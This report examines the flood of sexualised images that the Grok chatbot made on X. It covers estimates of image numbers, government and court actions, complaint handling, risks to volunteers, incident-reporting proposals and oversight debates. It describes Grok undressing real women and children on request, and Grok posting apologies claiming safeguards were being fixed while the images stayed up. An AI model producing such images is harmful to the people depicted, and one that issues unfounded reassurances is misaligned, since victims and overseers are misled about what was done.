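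The Japanese offence of simple possession applies to people who keep such images for sexual purposes, so a volunteer who saved one as evidence should have a defence. But the police would have to believe that was the reason, and sending the file to a colleague for a second opinion could be a separate offence. American law gives a narrow defence to someone who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without showing them to anyone else, so a group that keeps an archive of evidence wouldn't qualify.

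In South Korea, the legal risk now extends to images of adults, because possessing a sexual deepfake is punishable by up to three years in prison. Anyone who entered a Telegram room today to find out which schools it targeted might have to explain why they were looking at the images.

People may also retaliate against the volunteers who report them. After Korean journalists wrote about the Telegram rooms in 2024, users opened a new room for making sexual fakes of female reporters. A removal request can also reveal who sent it. In 2017, people who had complained to Cloudflare about a neo-Nazi site found that the company had passed their names and email addresses to the site's operators. Some of the complainants received threats. Cloudflare has since allowed people to complain anonymously. Volunteers can also send requests from a shared group address, but laws that require the sender's name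 or signature, such as the Take It Down Act, limit their anonymity.

Looking at the images is also a strain. A removal specialist at the South Korean centre, who has colleagues and a salary, told AFP that the job was not easy. There seems to be no study of how volunteers who search for deepfakes cope, and someone working alone at night may have nobody to talk to. But much of the work doesn't require seeing the pictures clearly. Medeiros and colleagues mapped the 4chan community from text and other data without viewing or storing any images. A volunteer can likewise search for names, addresses and captions, set the browser to block pictures, and leave the final check to a hotline or the police.

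## Whether public complaints change the AI system itself

Even after volunteers get a fake nude removed, the program that made it can produce another within seconds. To prevent that, the developer has to change the program or how people can use it. The developer can restrict access, refuse certain requests, check each picture before releasing it, retrain the model to stop making sexual images of real people, or rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) quotes a lawsuit in which the state of Virginia says that the instructions for the chatbot Grok included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage.

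Suppose a generator produces 1,000 abusive images a day and volunteers get 100 of them removed. After 30 days, 27,000 are still online. If the developer instead installs a filter that stops 95% of them, 1,500 are online after 30 days, even with no removals. The filter doesn't affect older images, so victims still need removals. It may also refuse harmless requests, such as a woman's request to edit her own holiday photograph.

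Grok is a good test of whether complaints can change an AI system, because its developer, xAI, also owned X, where the images appeared. xAI could change the generator, delete the images, or both.

### The flood of Grok images

According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), fifteen consumer groups had already asked the authorities in August 2025 to investigate Grok Imagine. It was then part of a separate app that could produce nudity but made it harder to use real people's photographs.

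On 24 December Elon Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the site. They didn't need permission from the person who had posted the picture, and that person might never find out (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*). Users began typing requests under women's photographs, often asking for "a tiny bikini", and Grok's public account replied with the altered picture. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

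Governments reacted within days. The table sets their actions beside those of X and Musk. Ofcom is Britain's communications regulator.

| Date | Governments | X and Musk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report X to prosecutors; India gives X 72 hours to explain its countermeasures | Musk responds with a laughing emoji |
| 3 January | Malaysia says it will investigate | Musk says people who make illegal content with Grok will face consequences |
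| 5 January | Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain itself; the European Commission calls the content illegal | |
| 8 or 9 January | Ofcom's deadline arrives | X limits Grok's image-making on the network to paying users |
| 11 January | Malaysia and Indonesia impose temporary bans | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California announces an investigation | X says Grok's account will no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing |

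Sources differ on whether the first restriction came on 8 or 9 January, perhaps because of time zones, and on whether Malaysia and Indonesia blocked only Grok or all of X.

### Two estimates of the sexual images

Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual, and *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes both methods. The New York Times obtained the total number of images, 4.4 million, from a company that collects posts on X. It then ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, posted from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images that contained women, and the other judged whether those images were sexual. Journalists checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of the images, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

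The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed about 65% as sexualised, which implies just over three million sexualised images in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate rests on only 101 images, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

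The two percentages differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The CCDH included men and children as well as women, covered two more days, and treated anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The Times aimed for a conservative estimate. Neither group could measure consent, so both totals may include images of invented people and of users who wanted a picture of themselves in a bikini.

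Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. The CCDH's estimate includes images of children in underwear and swimwear, so his statement doesn't directly contradict it. A sexualised image of a child can be illegal without nudity.

In a third count, deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from Grok's account over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. That is about 160,000 a day, lower than the Times estimate of 200,000 a day on average. The next five largest websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*.

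### How X handled individual complaints

Women complained to X, Grok and the users who had made the requests. The Star describes the case of Maddie, a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images and heard nothing. When she reported a different post by one of the two users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules. Both images were still up when the article appeared.

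Other women say that X did respond, but badly. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, alleges in a lawsuit that Grok posted pictures of her without her hijab and in lingerie. She says that after she reported them, X hid them from her but not from anyone else, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). If this is true, a victim could wrongly believe that her complaint had worked. The court has not yet ruled on her allegations.

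Some women argued with the chatbot itself. Grok often apologised and said it would remove the images, but many stayed up. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a Grok post from around 2 January: "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot can write such a sentence without anyone at the company having decided anything, and Oh's count of 6,700 images an hour came three days later. One performer told The Star that she had posted a notice refusing consent and blocked Grok's account, but that neither had worked.

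These cases come from journalists and lawsuits, which are more likely to cover complaints that failed. X hasn't published how many reports it received about Grok's images or how many it acted on. But the cases are consistent with the 2024 Michigan audit, in which X removed none of the 25 fake nudes that researchers reported as non-consensual.

### Why X acted when it did

The order of events suggests that governments had more influence than individual complaints. Users had complained for more than a week before X restricted anything. The first restriction came at about the time of Ofcom's deadline. RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* gives that deadline as 9 January. The second restriction came on the Wednesday that California announced its investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *California Attorney General Issues Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*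 (2026).

But X was under other pressure too. Apple privately threatened in January to remove Grok from its App Store, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, and xAI could have lost many of its customers as a result. Newspapers were covering the images every day. X's engineers may also have needed a week or two to build a filter, although X could presumably have switched off the editing feature while they worked. Nobody outside the company can say which pressure mattered most.

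Users and journalists supplied the evidence that governments acted on. People made their requests in public, so a Reuters reporter could count 102 attempts to put someone in a bikini over a ten-minute period. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, the attorney general cited "numerous news reports" in demanding that xAI stop. Ofcom also opened its case after widespread reports. The consumer groups' warning in August, when there was no flood of images, seems to have had no effect.

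X's second restriction covered Grok's public account on X, but the Grok app and website, where users receive their pictures in private, kept producing sexual images. Public pressure may therefore have moved some of the abuse to places where victims, volunteers and journalists can't find it.

### Whether the changes lasted

Conger and colleagues report that the number of images on X fell significantly after the first restriction, even though paying users could still use Grok to undress people in images. By 22 January, Grok's account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Virginia argues that limiting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable".

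Later evidence is patchier. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-made images still on the Grok platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still made sexualised images of people when told they had not consented, but it doesn't say who ran the tests or when. In a complaint filed against one of its own users in mid-2026, xAI said its moderation system had refused and logged tens of thousands of attempts. As The Next Web observes, a system can refuse most requests and still produce many abusive pictures.

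### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

Neither the British nor the European investigation had produced a decision by early December. Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. In October it narrowed its case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. But it can't investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover that, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

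The European Commission said on 26 January that it would assess whether Grok's sexual images had reached people in the EU, and warned that it could impose interim measures (Fortune, 2026). The Digital Services Act already required X to identify and reduce the risks of its service. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found no assessment of Grok in any of them. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or just better enforcement of the old one.

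Baltimore sued xAI in March under consumer protection law (Stempel, 2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*). Virginia and Oregon filed similar suits on 23 November against SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, and several related companies. In a proposed class action by women whom Grok had depicted, a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

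Some of these cases could force changes to Grok itself. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in another class action want better safeguards as well as money. Virginia and Oregon are each seeking a court order. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, notes that the wording of any order would determine what the companies had to change and how much choice their engineers had. SpaceX referred reporters to a statement by X's safety team, which said that users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards and that the company had since tightened them.

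### More images than anyone could report

The Times estimated that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If finding an image, filling in a form and following up takes five minutes, reporting them all would take about 16,700 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 2,000 people. At that rate, Grok posted about 318,000 images every 38 hours, as many items as South Korea's national removal centre got taken down in all of 2025.

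A filter that stopped 95% of the images would have cut the number of people needed for the work from 2,000 to about 100. X could also have found and removed the images without any public reports, because Grok's own account had posted them all. It only had to decide which ones to delete, and it could have hidden every edited picture of a real person in the meantime. But few people seem to have worked on preventing such harm. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

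The Take It Down Act would have reduced the load only a little, even if its removal process had been in force, because it doesn't cover bikini pictures and many of these women may never have seen the images, so they couldn't have asked for removal.

### Getting a finding to the developer

A report to X concerns a single post, but someone who discovers that Grok will edit photos to undress anyone on request can report the fault in the system itself in several ways.

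Anyone can submit a news article or other account of harm involving an AI system to the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020. Editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event. The idea comes from aviation, where investigators study past accidents so that others can avoid repeating them. The database helps researchers and developers who choose to consult it, but no developer has to reply to an entry.

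The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor, which classifies AI incidents using news coverage. Software writes some of the text, which can introduce errors. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, an entry with text marked as AI-generated, describes around three million images as "non-consensual", but the CCDH's sample measured how many were sexualised, not how many lacked consent. The OECD warns that such entries don't represent its official views, and no company has a duty to answer them.

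Users can also test a system themselves. In 2020, Twitter users suspected that the program that cropped pictures for previews favoured white faces. They posted tall pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other to see which one Twitter would show. The company ran its own tests, found a small bias in favour of white people and women, and in 2021 stopped cropping most pictures in its phone apps. The users got the system changed, but the company was willing to investigate and they could run the test without hurting anyone.

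People who test AI systems for sexual abuse take bigger risks. A woman can safely ask Grok to undress a photograph of herself, but anyone who checks whether it will undress a child may be committing a crime. Testers may also break a company's terms of use. In 2023 Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) over how it had collected data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. In December 2025 the US government barred the CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, from entering the country, accusing him and four other Europeans of pressing technology companies to censor Americans.

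*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for such reports, drawing on how software companies handle security holes. Testers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules, so that a company could reproduce a fault and judge how urgent it was. Developers would run programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, not just security holes, and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it affects, since a trick that works on one model may also work on others.

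For Grok, such a report might have listed the editing feature, the wording that produced an undressed picture, how often it worked, and who could be harmed. xAI's engineers could have used it to build a filter, and other developers could have used it to check their own models. But a company's promise would protect testers only from that company, and a government could still punish them if a test was a crime. The proposal by itself also wouldn't oblige a developer to fix anything. A lack of information doesn't seem to have been the main problem with Grok, since its pictures were public.

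There is good evidence that outside complaints can change a generator, but most of it involves journalists or powerful complainants, who have far more influence than a student whose classmates have made fakes of her. In January 2024 Microsoft tightened the safeguards on its image tool Designer after the news site 404 Media reported that people were using it to make sexual pictures of celebrities such as Taylor Swift. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its video generator Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos.

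Regulators can demand an answer, and this sometimes gets quick results. During its investigation, Ofcom found that people could view pornography through some X accounts without proving they were adults. It told X, which immediately changed its system without waiting for a ruling or a fine. The fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, but this is one of the clearest cases of a specific finding leading to a change.

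### Whether crowds can replace central oversight

R Street, the think tank that studied AI note writers, argues for relying on crowds with little regulation. It says Community Notes works because ordinary people with different politics have to agree, and nobody needs the government's approval to take part. It argues that officials who oversee fact-checking gain a permanent way to pressure private speech, and that platforms might then remove lawful posts to please a regulator. It also says small developers couldn't afford to comply with 50 different sets of state AI rules. R Street accepts that the private sector hasn't solved misinformation, and it supports requiring companies to be open about how their systems perform.

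The worry about official pressure is reasonable, since a government that can make X restrict Grok within days could use the same influence against satire of its ministers. But R Street's evidence concerns false claims, which readers can weigh against a correction, whereas a note can't undo the harm done by a sexual fake. Small developers also matter less than R Street assumed, because X itself turned out to run most of the productive AI note writers.

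R Street wants to keep Section 230's protection for platforms, but says the law doesn't shield anyone from the consequences of their own unlawful conduct. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, told The Star that X was not a passive publisher because Grok had created the images. Someone could therefore agree with R Street about notes and still want courts to hold xAI responsible for Grok's images.

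The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) thinks crowds are useful but too fragile to work alone. De la Fuente and colleagues, writing for ISD, found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust community notes, partly because of their collaborative design. X could lower its threshold to show more of the accurate notes that stay hidden on divisive subjects, but ISD suspects this would reduce trust. The number of active raters has also stayed roughly flat for two years. ISD therefore wants platforms to combine notes with professional fact-checking. It cites a study by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita that found notes linking to professional fact-checkers appeared 90 minutes sooner on average. The links may not be the cause, because fact-checkers tend to cover claims that are already getting attention.

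Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that has worked for Meta, likewise criticised Meta's decision in January 2025 to replace its American fact-checkers with notes. Fact-checkers have a financial interest here, since Meta pays for their work. They may still be right, but their reliance on Meta's money exposes a weakness in ISD's solution, because a platform can stop paying professionals as easily as it can ignore volunteers. R Street would add that many readers don't trust experts chosen by a government or a company. Fact-checkers are also no more able than volunteers to stop a generator from producing sexual images.

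Another objection is that companies save money by leaving victims to do unpaid work. One woman in the California class action says that a Grok picture of her stayed up for three days and that she missed work while trying to get it removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. If every woman in the Times estimate had spent 30 minutes on each picture, the total would have been 900,000 hours, or about 450 years of full-time work. xAI didn't have to pay for that time, so it had less reason to prevent the images. Volunteers can make this worse if they do so much of the work that the company doesn't need to hire more moderators.

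Companies still need victims' reports, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented and no filter catches everything. Some women would also rather control the process themselves than have a company decide for them. These are good reasons to keep a way to report images and to answer reports quickly, but they don't justify releasing a tool that edits strangers' photographs and waiting for those strangers to object.

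A company can also ask for consent before it makes the picture. In January a large group of US attorneys general asked xAI to let all X users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. If editing were off by default, Grok would refuse to edit users' photographs, and they would not have to find or report anything. The setting would protect only pictures that users had posted themselves, and a stranger could still save one and upload it to another generator.
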